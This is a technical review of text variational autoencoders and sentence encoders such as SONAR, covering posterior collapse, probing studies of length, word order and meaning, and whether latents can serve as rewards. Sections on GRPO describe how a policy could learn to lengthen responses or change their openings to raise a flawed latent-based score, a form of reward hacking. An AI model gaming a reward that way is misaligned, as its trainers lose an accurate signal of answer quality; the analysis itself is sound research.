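Newer text VAEs often use pretrained language models as both encoder and decoder. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) describes several of them, including Optimus, which uses BERT as its encoder and GPT-2 as its decoder. Optimus lets the latent influence every layer of GPT-2, which makes the latent easier for the decoder to use. But a stronger decoder can also predict text better without the latent, so pretraining doesn't remove the pressure toward collapse.

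*LaDiR* (2025) compresses written reasoning into several latent vectors, using a fine-tuned language model as the encoder and a frozen one as the decoder. Freezing the decoder prevents one step toward posterior collapse, because training can't change its weights to give the latents less influence. But the decoder could already predict text well before the latents were added, and it sees the true earlier tokens during training, so the encoder may still gain little from storing what those tokens imply.

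*Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) weights the KL term and adds a masked-token prediction loss, whose stated purpose is to stop the encoder from "collapsing semantically while the decoder merely memorizes surface text". This failure differs from a rate of zero because the latent could hold a lot of information, most of it about wording.

Other designs weaken or replace the autoregressive decoder. *Autoregressivity in the Latent Space of a GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) gives the latents a sequential structure and has the decoder produce all tokens in parallel. The decoder therefore can't use earlier tokens to predict later ones, much as in the Penn Treebank experiment with hidden words.

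VADD is a language model that generates text by diffusion (repeatedly refining a corrupted sequence). *E-MoE* (2026) reports that VADD's latent came close to collapse despite annealing, with its rate falling to about 0.14 nats per token. E-MoE's own discrete latent settled at about 0.65 nats per token without annealing. But over a sequence of 128 tokens, 0.14 nats per token comes to about 18 nats, more than twice the highest target that Bosc and Vincent used for whole documents. That is very little for reconstructing the text but would be ample for recording its topic or a judgment of its quality.

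No remedy has become standard, and researchers continue to propose new ones, such as the equalization of variances in *λ-VAE* (2026).

### Which words the latent helps to predict

Bowman and colleagues hoped that the latent would hold style, topic and high-level syntax and leave the details to the decoder. Bosc and Vincent tested this by checking where in a text the latent lowers the reconstruction loss.

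Their baseline is an LSTM language model of the same size as the VAE's decoder. A fully collapsed VAE behaves just like this baseline, so an improvement over it shows what the latent contributes. If ℓ_LM(i) is the baseline's average loss at position i and ℓ(i) is the VAE's, the relative improvement is

max(ℓ_LM(i) − ℓ(i), 0) / ℓ_LM(i).

Bosc and Vincent argue that a gain at position i comes mainly from information about word i itself. When the decoder predicts a word during training, it has already received the true preceding words, so storing those in the latent gives no further help. Information about a later word can help predict an earlier one, but words further apart are less correlated.

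The training data were four English datasets of about 100,000 documents each. AGNews (news) and Yahoo (questions) have topic labels, four for AGNews and ten for Yahoo. Amazon and Yelp (reviews) have sentiment labels, five for Amazon and two for Yelp. The latents had 4 or 16 coordinates, and free bits held the rate near 2 or 8 nats. A rate of 8 nats is more than enough to record the label perfectly, which takes at most 2.3 nats, but it can cover only part of the text, since the language model's average loss was 129 nats per document on AGNews and 35 on Yelp.

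The VAE's gains over the language model were concentrated at the start and end of the text. With a target rate of 8, its loss was around 50% lower on the first tokens and towards the end, but much closer to the language model's in the middle. On Yelp with a target rate of 2, the VAE did worse than the language model between positions 6 and 13. The peak in gains at the end reflects length. The second-to-last token in Yelp reviews is a punctuation mark that always precedes the end marker, so knowing its position means knowing the review's length.

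Bosc and Vincent suggest that the encoder favors the opening words because their loss is high early in training, when the decoder has little or no context for them. These words then account for a large share of the gradient, which trains the encoder to store them. The objective does not later favor storing other content instead, since encoding one nat of information about an unpredictable first word already reduces the reconstruction loss by a full nat.

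### Remembering the first word and the length

A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the decoder can reproduce what was stored. Bosc and Vincent therefore encoded test documents with a target rate of 8, decoded them, and counted how often the first word and the exact number of words matched the original. For comparison, they built a baseline that uses only the document's label and always predicts the most common first word and length for that label. A VAE whose latent held only the label would get the same score.

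They also trained simple classifiers to predict the label from either the first three words or all the words. The last column gives the three-word classifier's F1 score as a share of the all-word classifier's.

| Dataset | First word, VAE | First word, label only | Exact length, VAE | Exact length, label only | Three-word classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 29.6% | 12.9% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 80.8% |
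| Amazon | 42.4% | 14.0% | 13.0% | 0% | 60.7% |
| Yahoo | 56.6% | 11.3% | 17.1% | 4.9% | 30.3% |
| Yelp | 53.0% | 14.1% | 33.7% | 9.7% | 85.4% |

The VAE reproduced the first word two to five times as often as the label-only baseline. It was worse at reproducing the length, and on AGNews it did worse than the baseline. The length test counts only exact matches, so a latent that recorded the length to within two or three words would usually fail it, but could still make a reward favour longer responses.

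The three-word test explains why text VAEs can appear to capture topic. An AGNews item often opens with the name of a country, a company or an athlete, which is nearly enough to identify the topic, so an encoder that memorizes the opening will also do well when probed for topic. On Yahoo, the first three words reveal little about the topic, and the same kind of encoder did much worse than a classifier that saw the whole text.

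The same ambiguity affects probes for response quality. Suppose good answers in a dataset usually begin by restating the question, while bad ones begin with an apology. A probe could then predict quality quite well from a latent that stored only the first few words. A policy trained on that probe's score could raise it by changing the opening, without improving the rest of the answer.

### Encouraging the latent to hold topic and sentiment

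Bosc and Vincent tried three ways to discourage memorization. A bag-of-words encoder receives the words without their order, so it cannot directly identify which came first. A unigram decoder predicts a single distribution over words for the whole text, so information about the opening helps it no more than information about any other part. To generate text, they then froze the encoder and trained an ordinary decoder on its latents. Their third variant averages the states of a frozen, pretrained language model over the text and learns only the mapping from that average to the latent.

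The table gives F1 scores for classifiers trained on all the labelled data to predict the label from sampled latents. The bottom row is for the classifier that takes all the words as input.

| Representation | AGNews | Amazon | Yahoo | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled LSTM encoder, ordinary decoder | 83.3 | 34.0 | 36.6 | 84.1 |
| Bag-of-words encoder, ordinary decoder | 83.1 | 38.9 | 42.6 | 85.0 |
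| Pooled LSTM encoder, unigram decoder | 83.9 | 38.2 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| Frozen language model as encoder | 83.5 | 40.0 | 41.7 | 84.4 |
| All the words, no latent | 89.0 | 48.9 | 63.0 | 96.5 |

The variants helped on Amazon and Yahoo, where the opening words reveal less about the label. On AGNews and Yelp, memorizing the opening already worked nearly as well. On Yahoo, even the best latents predicted the label much less well than the all-word classifier, although a rate of 8 nats was more than enough to store the topic.

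Training with the unigram decoder also reduced copying. With a pooled LSTM encoder on Yahoo, the share of reconstructions with the right first word fell from 58.7% to 37.7%, and the share with the right length fell from 18.4% to 11.0%. However, perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, rose from 48.6 to 50.0. With the unigram decoder, the bag-of-words and LSTM encoders gave very similar results, so the choice of decoder mattered more than the choice of encoder.

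The frozen language model followed a different pattern, with latents that were among the best for predicting topic on Yahoo and reconstructions that still had the right first word 51.9% of the time. Latents can therefore hold more information about the topic without losing the opening words, even at a rate of 8.

These experiments support the premise that reconstruction favours surface features, but only for small LSTMs with very low rates. They also show that changing the architecture can reduce this bias without any labels. However, they tested for topic and sentiment, which a classifier can predict well while ignoring word order. Whether an answer is correct often depends on relations between words that a bag-of-words encoder discards, so these remedies may not help with correctness.

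A higher rate would let the latent code store more information of every kind. Bosc and Vincent advise against it because earlier work found that VAEs with higher rates fit the data worse and generate less coherent text. These problems are serious for a text generator but matter less for a reward, which uses only the encoder.

### The mean of a latent and its samples

Anyone using a VAE's latent outside the model has to choose between the encoder's mean and the random sample that the decoder receives. Bosc and Vincent found that language researchers commonly used the mean without explaining why, and showed that this can be misleading.

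Two VAEs trained on Yelp without free bits collapsed, one to a rate of 0.0001 nats and the other, whose encoder had first been trained in a plain autoencoder, to 0.0002 nats. Classifiers trained to predict sentiment from samples of the posterior had F1 scores of 49.5 and 49.6, respectively, which is chance. Classifiers trained on the posterior means scored 64.7 and 81.5.

This can happen because the rate limits what a sample can reveal, but not what the mean can. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +0.02 for positive reviews and −0.02 for negative ones. Its KL term is ½ × 0.02² = 0.0002 nats. A classifier that checks the sign of the mean is always right, while one that checks the sign of a sample is right only 50.8% of the time, because the noise is fifty times as large as the mean.

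Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, found similar traces in image models in which only some of the coordinates had collapsed. In one VAE for pictures of simple shapes, 118 of the 128 coordinates collapsed. A classifier using only the means of those 118 identified the shape 53.7% of the time, against 33.3% for chance. In a smaller VAE trained on photographs of toys, the collapsed coordinates gave roughly chance accuracy at their original scale. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance made some of their content usable, and adding them to the active coordinates then raised accuracy from 54.1% to 60.5%. They conclude that collapse shrinks a coordinate's variation but does not necessarily erase its content.

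A reward would probably use the posterior mean, since it gives the same response the same score every time. The score can then depend on information that the decoder never receives. Cosine similarity can cause this because it ignores vector length, so two means within 0.02 of zero can still have a cosine anywhere from −1 to 1. A penalty based on Mahalanobis distance has a similar effect because it enlarges differences along directions that hardly vary.

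The information in a collapsed mean can be useful, as the score of 81.5 shows, but we can't tell what that information is from the rate or the reconstruction quality. Bosc and Vincent attribute the higher score to remnants of the earlier autoencoder training, which the VAE objective shrank but did not remove.

A reward computed from samples of a collapsed latent carries no information about the response. If the latent has 16 coordinates and each is standard Gaussian noise, the cosine between two samples averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, so encoding the same response twice could give clearly different rewards.

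### How GRPO amplifies meaningless differences

A reward that hardly varies can still harm the policy under GRPO, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges even tiny differences in reward.

Suppose a scoring head uses a logistic function to turn a latent into a score between 0 and 1, and the latent has collapsed. The head's input is then close to zero, so every score is close to 0.5. Four responses to a prompt might score 0.5001, 0.5002, 0.4999 and 0.4998. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.00016, so the normalized advantages are about 0.63, 1.26, −0.63 and −1.26. (Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.55, 1.10, −0.55 and −1.10.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two responses, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference.

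*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, proves that in general, with the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group of G responses add up to G − 1 unless all the scores are equal. Implementations often add a small constant ε to the standard deviation, which weakens the effect if ε is large enough. In the example, an ε of 0.000001 changes almost nothing, an ε of 0.0001 lowers the top advantage from 1.26 to 0.77, and an ε of 0.01 lowers it to 0.02.

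The effect on the policy depends on where the differences come from. If they come from sampling noise, a response is as likely to receive a positive advantage as a negative one. The updates then have no consistent direction, but they still move the policy at random and obscure useful signals. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

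Differences between means are repeatable. If the mean even weakly encodes response length, longer responses will receive higher advantages in group after group, and the policy can learn to write longer responses, which is a form of reward hacking. Random noise instead makes training inefficient and unstable.

This can happen even when the latent collapses only partially. Responses to the same prompt usually share a topic and often begin with the same words. A low-rate latent that holds mainly the topic and the opening may separate responses to different prompts well, but GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. If four responses open identically, GRPO turns any small differences in their scores into full-sized advantages.

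Experiments with other kinds of reward show that the amplification can do damage. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.74% to 52.57%. On mathematics problems, where the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, normalization made little difference. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation. Reward models gave nearly identical scores to the images in a group, normalization magnified the gaps, and the policy over-optimized them. None of these rewards came from a text autoencoder's latent, but the advantages are calculated the same way whatever produces the scores.

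There are two simple ways to avoid the amplification. Dr. GRPO, one of the variants compared in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), leaves out the division, so the advantages in the example stay at 0.0001 and 0.0002 in size. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. If that were 0.1, the largest advantage would be 0.002. Either change keeps a group with almost identical scores from having as much influence as one with a wide spread. Neither would remove a consistent bias towards length or a particular opening, since that can produce wide spreads too.

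## What larger sentence encoders hold: length, words, order and meaning

The VAEs that memorized opening words could store only a small part of a text. Some sentence encoders now output about a thousand numbers, which can be enough to reproduce a sentence almost word for word. Studying these encoders tests the second premise of the argument against latent rewards, that latents hold mostly surface features because their capacity is limited.

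### How a probing study works

To test whether a sentence vector records the sentence's length, a researcher freezes a trained encoder, runs it over many thousands of sentences and labels each one with a length band, such as "9 to 12 words". The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the band from the vector and measures its accuracy on sentences it has not seen. The baseline for comparison is a classifier that always guesses the most common band. If a fifth of the sentences fall into that band, the baseline is 20%.

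A low score doesn't prove that the property is absent, because the vector may store it in a form that a small classifier can't extract. A high score can also mislead, because the classifier may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as when the opening words of a news item indicate its topic. The classifier may also have learned the answer from patterns in its own training data, using little information from the vector.

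Researchers use controls to detect these problems. They can remove the sentence vector and see whether the score falls, or run the same probe on an encoder with random weights. In a control task, they keep the vectors and the classifier but replace the real labels with arbitrary ones, such as by randomly assigning each word to group A or group B. If the classifier learns the arbitrary groups nearly as well as the real property, it has enough capacity to memorize, and its success on the real property is weak evidence of how the encoder organizes information.

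Even a well-controlled probe can't show that a property affects the distances between sentence vectors or that the decoder uses it. Researchers study distances by checking which sentences are nearest neighbours, and they study the decoder's use of a property by changing the vector and decoding the result.

### Length and order in early autoencoders

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, trained LSTM autoencoders on a million Wikipedia sentences, with latents of 100 to 1,000 dimensions. One probe predicted which of eight length bands a sentence fell into. With enough dimensions, its accuracy was between 82% and 87%, compared with 20.1% for always guessing the most common band. A second probe received the latent and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. With the largest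 latent, it was right 91% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. A third probe, which predicted whether a given word occurred in the sentence, also beat chance.

For comparison, they tested a representation that averages the vectors of a sentence's words and so discards their order. It still scored 70% on word order. When they removed the sentence vector and gave the probe only the two words, the score fell by only about 3 points, because some English words usually come before others. The autoencoder's score dropped much further when they removed its sentence vector, so its latents do record order.

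The average also did surprisingly well on length, at 45% to 65%. Adi and colleagues traced this mainly to the size of the vector. Word vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel when averaged, so the average shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n words. A sentence four times as long gets a vector about half the size. A probe can use vector size to estimate length, but a reward based on cosine similarity can't, because cosine ignores it.

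In another control, Adi and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence. The autoencoders were trained only on normal English, but probes on the shuffled sentences did about as well as before. The decoder's reconstructions got much worse. With the largest latent, their BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences match the original on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Adi and colleagues concluded that the encoder is a general-purpose recorder of sequences and that most of the knowledge of English is in the decoder. This is a problem for latent rewards, which usually keep the encoder and discard the decoder. Adi and colleagues also tested skip-thought, an encoder trained to predict the neighbouring sentences instead of its own input. Shuffling lowered its length score from 82.1% to 68.2%, so its encoding depends more on normal English than the autoencoders' encodings do.

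The word-content score peaked at 750 dimensions and then fell while BLEU kept rising, so better reconstruction didn't always mean a more readable latent. Adi and colleagues suggest that the largest decoder predicted words well enough to rely less on the encoder. Their probes found surface features but didn't test for meaning, so the results don't show that the latent lacks anything else.

### Reconstruction compared with other training

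Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, trained the same networks on several tasks, so comparing them can show what reconstruction itself contributes. Their autoencoder and translation systems both learned from English sentences in the proceedings of the European Parliament. The probes used sentences of 5 to 28 words from novels, with 100,000 training examples for each of ten properties.

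The table gives percentage accuracy on seven of the ten tasks for an LSTM that reads in both directions and keeps the largest value of each coordinate. "Word content" means identifying which of 1,000 words the sentence contains, and "tree depth" means determining how deeply its grammatical structure is nested. The remaining labels refer to detecting whether two neighbouring words have changed places ("swapped words"), whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original ("odd word"), and whether two joined clauses have been reversed ("clause order").

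| Training | Length | Word content | Tree depth | Swapped words | Tense | Odd word | Clause order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 73.3 | 88.8 | 46.2 | 70.6 | 89.2 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| Reconstruction | 99.1 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 73.4 | 71.7 |
| Translation into French | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 73.7 | 89.5 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| Predicting the next sentence | 66.0 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 73.8 | 90.3 | 73.6 | 71.0 |
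| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 71.7 | 87.3 | 41.6 | 65.1 | 86.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| No network (average of word vectors) | 66.6 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 89.1 | 54.2 | 54.8 |

The network with random weights, an important control, does well because its input word vectors already contain a lot of information and its architecture preserves some of it. Training on reconstruction raised the length score from 73.3% to 99.1% but changed the syntactic and semantic scores very little. Among those, clause order gained the most, at 3.4 points, and tense got slightly worse. Random weights scored 73.3% on the odd-word task, so the trained network's 73.4% is little evidence that reconstruction taught it semantics.

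The length result probably reflects what the decoder has to produce. An autoencoder's output must be exactly as long as its input, while a French translation is only roughly as long as its English source and the next sentence can be any length. Another encoder in the study was trained to output the sentence's parse tree, whose size also depends on the input, and it scored 93.3% on length.

Probe accuracy on word content fell instead, from 88.8% to 17.5%, although the decoder needs this information to reconstruct the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the latent stores the words in a complex form that the probe can't easily extract. Their list of training-task scores omits the autoencoder, so the alternative may be that it reconstructed sentences poorly and had lost many of the words. Either way, training on reconstruction doesn't make every surface feature easy to extract.

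They also tested the encoders on eleven practical tasks. The reconstruction-trained LSTM did worse than its random-weight counterpart on ten of them. On film-review sentiment, its accuracy was 70.8%, compared with 79.9% for random weights and 77.7% for training on translation. On a standard test of similarity in meaning, the scores were 55.1, 70.2 and 68.8, in the same order. Reconstruction training did improve a convolutional encoder on all eleven tasks, but from a weaker starting point. Training on translation into French gave better results than reconstruction on every task with all three architectures they tried.

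The autoencoder may have done poorly partly because of how it stored words, rather than because it kept wording at the expense of meaning. Across the more than forty encoders in the study, those with higher word-content scores tended to do better on every practical task, while those with higher length scores did worse on most. A classifier can often recognize sentiment from a few telling words, so an encoder that makes individual words hard to detect is at a disadvantage.

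### Testing whether a latent is more than a bag of words

A latent might encode only which words a sentence contains, leaving the decoder to put them in a likely order. Xu and Durrett (2018), in *Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders*, tested this with VAEs trained on the Penn Treebank. Their main model places each latent on a sphere and fixes how tightly samples cluster around the direction the encoder outputs. The KL term, or rate, depends only on that tightness, so training can't reduce it to zero.

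Xu and Durrett represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors, which ignores order. They then trained one small network to predict the latent from this average and another to predict the average from the latent. If the latent were just a bag of words, both predictions should be good. For the spherical VAE, the cosine similarity between prediction and target was 0.77 when predicting the word average but only 0.57 when predicting the latent. For an ordinary Gaussian VAE, it was 0.74 in both directions. They concluded that the spherical latent contains information beyond the choice of words.

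However, the two cosines aren't on the same scale. Averages of word vectors tend to be similar because sentences share common words, so even a poor prediction of the average can have a high cosine. The part of the latent that the words don't predict could also be noise.

Xu and Durrett found stronger evidence in a second experiment, where they gave the average of the word vectors to a decoder that had no access to the preceding words. The loss was 106 nats per sentence without a latent and 93 with the spherical latent, including a rate of 11.4. The latent therefore lowered the reconstruction loss by about 24 nats, even though the decoder already had a summary of the vocabulary. The Gaussian VAE nearly collapsed and gained nothing. The spherical latents also moved further when the researchers swapped more pairs of neighbouring words, which suggests that some of the extra information was word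 order. Order matters for correctness, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same words, but a latent can change with word order without encoding how the meaning changes.

### SONAR learned mainly from translation

Much of the recent evidence concerns SONAR, a sentence encoder and decoder for 200 languages from Meta. Researchers often call it a text autoencoder because it can turn a sentence into a vector and back, but reconstruction played a small part in its training. Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, started from a large translation model and made its decoder work from a single vector, the average of the encoder's outputs. They then trained the system with the loss

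L = L_translation + 0.1 L_distance + 0.01 L_denoising.

The distance term is the squared difference between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. The denoising term is the loss for rebuilding a sentence from a damaged copy. The encoder was then frozen, and the decoder was trained further on random mixtures of the vectors of a sentence and its translation. Results on SONAR therefore can't be attributed to reconstruction alone.

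In one of their examples, the decoder's output keeps the name, job and university of a professor of medicine but changes "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". Here SONAR lost some of the wording and kept the meaning, the reverse of what the argument predicts. Duquenne and colleagues caution that a decoder can also fill in information using language patterns it has learned, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that every detail was in the vector.

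### Length in SONAR's vectors

In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) used SONAR to search for paraphrases that mislead image-segmentation models. They also encoded 790 short descriptions and questions and correlated each coordinate of the vectors with the number of tokens in the text. Coordinate 654 had a correlation of −0.956, so a linear fit to it accounts for about 91% of the variation in length.

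A single high correlation among hundreds of coordinates could be a fluke, so they also looked at 100 coordinates chosen at random. Their average correlation with length, ignoring sign, was 0.20, compared with about 0.03 expected from pure noise with 790 texts. Coordinate 654 is therefore exceptional, but many other coordinates also contain traces of length. Some of this may reflect format, because the collection mixes short fragments with full questions.

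The paper gives SONAR's embedding size as 768, but *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024), which extracted vectors from the released models, reports 1,024. Coordinate 654 exists at either size, so the discrepancy may be only a slip, but anyone repeating the analysis would need to check which vectors it used.

The finding shows that length is present and extremely easy to read, but not how much it affects distances, since one coordinate in a thousand may contribute very little. Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *The Semantic Bottleneck*, used a measure that comes closer to this question. They wanted to reconstruct sentences from brain recordings through a sentence vector, and compared three encoders before choosing one because they worried that their system would learn to predict length instead of meaning.

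They measured length bias as the rank correlation between a sentence's length and its position along the leading principal components of the vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. A value near 1 means that sorting sentences by position would nearly sort them by length. To measure how much the vectors preserve, they turned sentences into vectors and back and scored the results with BERTScore.

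| Encoder | Round-trip reconstruction | Length bias | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 0.981 | 0.819 | 1,024 |
| T5 | 0.813 | 0.569 | 768 |
| ADA | 0.888 | 0.432 | 1,536 |

SONAR had the best reconstruction but also the strongest length bias. In a plot of its vectors, shorter and longer sentences fell in separate regions. Landau and colleagues chose ADA partly because of this bias.

Comparing these three encoders can't establish that training for reconstruction causes length bias, because they differ in training data, training objective, architecture and size. SONAR comes with a decoder trained for its vectors, while the other two need a separate inversion method, so the reconstruction scores depend partly on how the vectors are turned back into text. T5 also has a higher length bias than ADA, even though it reconstructs text less well. Training on translation could produce length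 bias on its own, since a long sentence usually has a long translation. In Conneau and colleagues' experiment, the translation-trained encoder scored higher on length than the one with random weights.

A direct test would be to train one architecture on the same data with different amounts of reconstruction and then measure length bias. Duquenne and colleagues trained such a set of encoders while developing SONAR, but they compared the encoders on translation, reconstruction and retrieval, not on length.

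Even with a bias of 0.819, length may not determine most of the distance between two sentences. Landau and colleagues estimate that SONAR's vectors effectively vary along about 197 directions. If the leading directions account for only a modest share of the total variation, the others can still place sentences with similar meanings close together.

### Meaning and retrieval across languages

Cross-lingual retrieval tests whether sentence encoders capture meaning. Researchers encode sentences in many languages along with their English translations. For each non-English sentence, they find the English vector with the highest cosine similarity and count an error if it isn't the translation. An English sentence and its Japanese translation share almost no wording, so success depends mostly on content. Length can help a little, because translations of long sentences tend to be long, but it can't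 distinguish between sentences of similar length.

SONAR made errors on 1.4% of sentences, averaged over 200 languages. Two earlier encoders, LASER3 and LaBSE, had error rates of 5.1% and 10.7%. SONAR's decoder could also translate from a single vector almost as well as the original translation model, which uses a separate vector for every token. It averaged 32.7 BLEU for translation into English, compared with 35.2 for the original model.

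Duquenne and colleagues' comparison of training losses shows how reconstruction affects retrieval. All the encoders in the table have the same architecture and starting point. BLEU scores and error rates are averages over the 200 languages.

| Training loss | Reconstruction (BLEU) | Translation into English (BLEU) | Retrieval errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 33.2 | 1.3% |
| Translation + reconstruction | 94.6 | 17.6 | 15.9% |
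| Translation + 0.1 denoising | 41.6 | 31.6 | 2.6% |
| SONAR's combination | 32.4 | 32.9 | 1.4% |

With plain reconstruction added, the vectors could reproduce text almost perfectly, but retrieval errors rose twelvefold. Vectors that reproduce nearly every word must still encode the meaning, so the change is in how they are arranged. If a French and a German sentence must both produce the same English translation, the decoder's task is easiest when their vectors are close together. Requiring each vector to reproduce its own sentence's exact wording as well favors keeping them apart.

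This is the clearest evidence in the literature on how to revise the premise. With enough capacity, reconstruction leaves meaning in the latent but can make distances a poor measure of it. A reward based on similarity would then be less reliable, even if a suitable probe could recover everything. However, the experiment compared vectors across languages, so part of the distance may come from the language itself, and the effect on paraphrases within English could be smaller. The amount and type of reconstruction also matter, since denoising with a weight of 0.1 raised errors only to 2.6%.

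Zinkovich and colleagues checked whether paraphrases of an English text were among its nearest neighbours in SONAR. The groups of paraphrases were about as distinct as in CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, but became less distinct for longer sentences. Both meaning and length thus affect SONAR's distances, and Zinkovich and colleagues warn that two texts of different lengths may look less similar than they are.

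SONAR's distances also agree less well with human judgment than those of newer encoders. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) compares encoders on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The correlation with the human ratings was 0.71 for SONAR, 0.82 for its successor, OmniSONAR, and between 0.83 and 0.85 for three general-purpose embedding models. OmniSONAR uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the vectors of translations together and pushes those of other sentences away.

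Producing text from the latent still helped. In a harder version of the retrieval test, the candidates include altered sentences with, for example, a different name or number. An encoder trained only with the contrastive loss made errors 16.2% of the time, and adding a decoder that had to produce the translation cut this to 9.0%. The decoder's loss trains the encoder to keep details it could otherwise easily drop. But because the decoder produces a translation, its loss doesn't reward preserving the original wording, whereas a reconstruction loss would.

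### Style survives, and the decoder uses it

*Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (Shardlow, 2025) tested whether SONAR preserves how difficult a sentence is to read. One dataset contained 2,000 sentences from difficult texts and simplified versions of them. The originals had an average US school grade level of 11.25 and the simplified versions 8.46. After SONAR encoded and decoded the sentences, the averages were 11.18 and 8.55, so about 94% of the difference remained.

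The grade formula uses only words per sentence and syllables per word, so preserving length would account for part of this result. Shardlow also used a classifier trained to predict language-learning levels. On its scale, the gap between the two sets was 0.35 before the round trip and 0.31 after.

Shardlow then tested whether the decoder uses this information by changing the latents directly. A small network learned to turn the vector of a difficult sentence into the vector of its simpler counterpart, and SONAR's decoder turned the result into text. On new sentences, the average grade level fell from 11.7 to 8.3, close to the 8.2 of simplified versions written by people. The decoder therefore responds to the part of the latent that encodes difficulty.

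However, in changing the style, the network also changed some of the content. Its edited sentences were less faithful than simplifications by the language model GPT-3.5, scoring 0.59 compared with 0.73 on BLEURT, an automatic metric trained on human ratings of fluency and preservation of meaning.

### From sentences to long responses

Most of these experiments used single sentences, while a language model's response may run to many paragraphs. Details seem to become harder to recover as the text gets longer. Adi and colleagues found that the accuracy of their word-content probe fell roughly linearly with sentence length, and xRAG lost most names and numbers when it compressed whole passages into one vector. An encoder for whole responses may therefore face the capacity limit that a sentence encoder of the same size largely avoids.

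One way around this is to give each sentence its own vector, which helped xRAG keep more numbers. Janeiro and colleagues trained a language model called Spectrum to read sequences of such vectors from OmniSONAR. Spectrum was trained only on English text but scored 61% on XBelebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test, and outperformed Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary token-based language model. Answering such questions requires facts from the passage, so the vectors must preserve many of them in a form that another network can use. But Spectrum is a full language model with extensive training of its own, and a cosine similarity or a small scoring head could extract much less from the same vectors.

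## Whether correctness and helpfulness can be read from a latent

The third premise of the argument against latent rewards is that the latent does not encode correctness or helpfulness, or encodes them too weakly for a probe to recover. An encoder can preserve every claim in a response without recording whether those claims are correct. A latent could also encode correctness but not helpfulness, or the reverse.

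A response is correct if its claims are true and its final answer solves the problem in the prompt. It is helpful if it gives the asker what they needed, which also depends on relevance, completeness and clarity. If someone asks how long to boil an egg, "more than a minute" is correct but useless. Good instructions with one minor slip may still be helpful. People also disagree about helpfulness and often prefer longer or tidier answers, so helpfulness ratings tend to partly reflect surface features.

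### A matched-pair test

If the right answers in a dataset average 60 words and the wrong ones 90, a probe could predict correctness well from length alone. Length is easy to read from SONAR embeddings, where Zinkovich and colleagues showed that one coordinate tracks it almost linearly. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) warns that natural text also confounds truth with style, topic and how often a phrase occurs, so a probe trained on it may detect those instead.

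A fair test is designed to remove the shortcuts. For example, the prompts "What is 3 + 4?" and "What is 3 + 5?" can each be paired with both "7" and "8". Each prompt and each answer then appears in one right pairing and one wrong one, so nothing about the prompt alone or the answer alone, including the answer's length and vocabulary, predicts the label. The encoder needs both as input and has to process them together. If it encodes them separately and a linear probe takes both latents as input, the probe's score is the sum of a prompt part and an answer part. The scores of the two right pairings then add up to the same total as those of the two wrong pairings, so the probe can't rank both right pairings above both wrong ones.

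The same design works for longer responses. A researcher changes only one decisive token in a correct solution and finds a second prompt for which the changed version is right. The probe should be trained on some problems and tested on others, or it could memorize the facts. If the matching has worked, a baseline classifier that receives only length, word counts and format should score about 50%, and the probe on the latent has to score higher. Running the same probe on a language model's internal activations would show whether the task is feasible.

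Matched examples are harder to construct for helpfulness than for correctness. Instructions for renewing a passport and for replacing a lost one can have the same length and format, but each helps with only one of those requests. Pairing each set of instructions with both requests tests relevance, but not clarity or completeness.

No study appears to have run this test for correctness on the latents of a text autoencoder, though a less visible one may exist. It's unclear whether anyone has tried it for helpfulness. Good results on topic or sentiment don't show that either quality can be read from a latent, because a few telling words can reveal topic or sentiment. Conneau and colleagues' odd-word task comes a little closer to testing correctness, since replacing a word at random often makes a sentence implausible, but a wrong answer can still be plausible.

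### Near-identical sentences in SONAR's space

The closest evidence comes from the harder version of the cross-lingual retrieval test. Its candidates include near-copies of the true translation that negate it, swap an adjective for its opposite, change "may" to "will", or alter a name or number. Janeiro and colleagues report error rates on this test for the 80 languages that all the encoders in their comparison cover.

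| Encoder | 201 languages, ordinary test | 201 languages, with near-copies | 80 languages, ordinary test | 80 languages, with near-copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONAR | 1.4% | 15.3% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| MEXMA | 15.9% | 35.8% | 0.1% | 7.8% |
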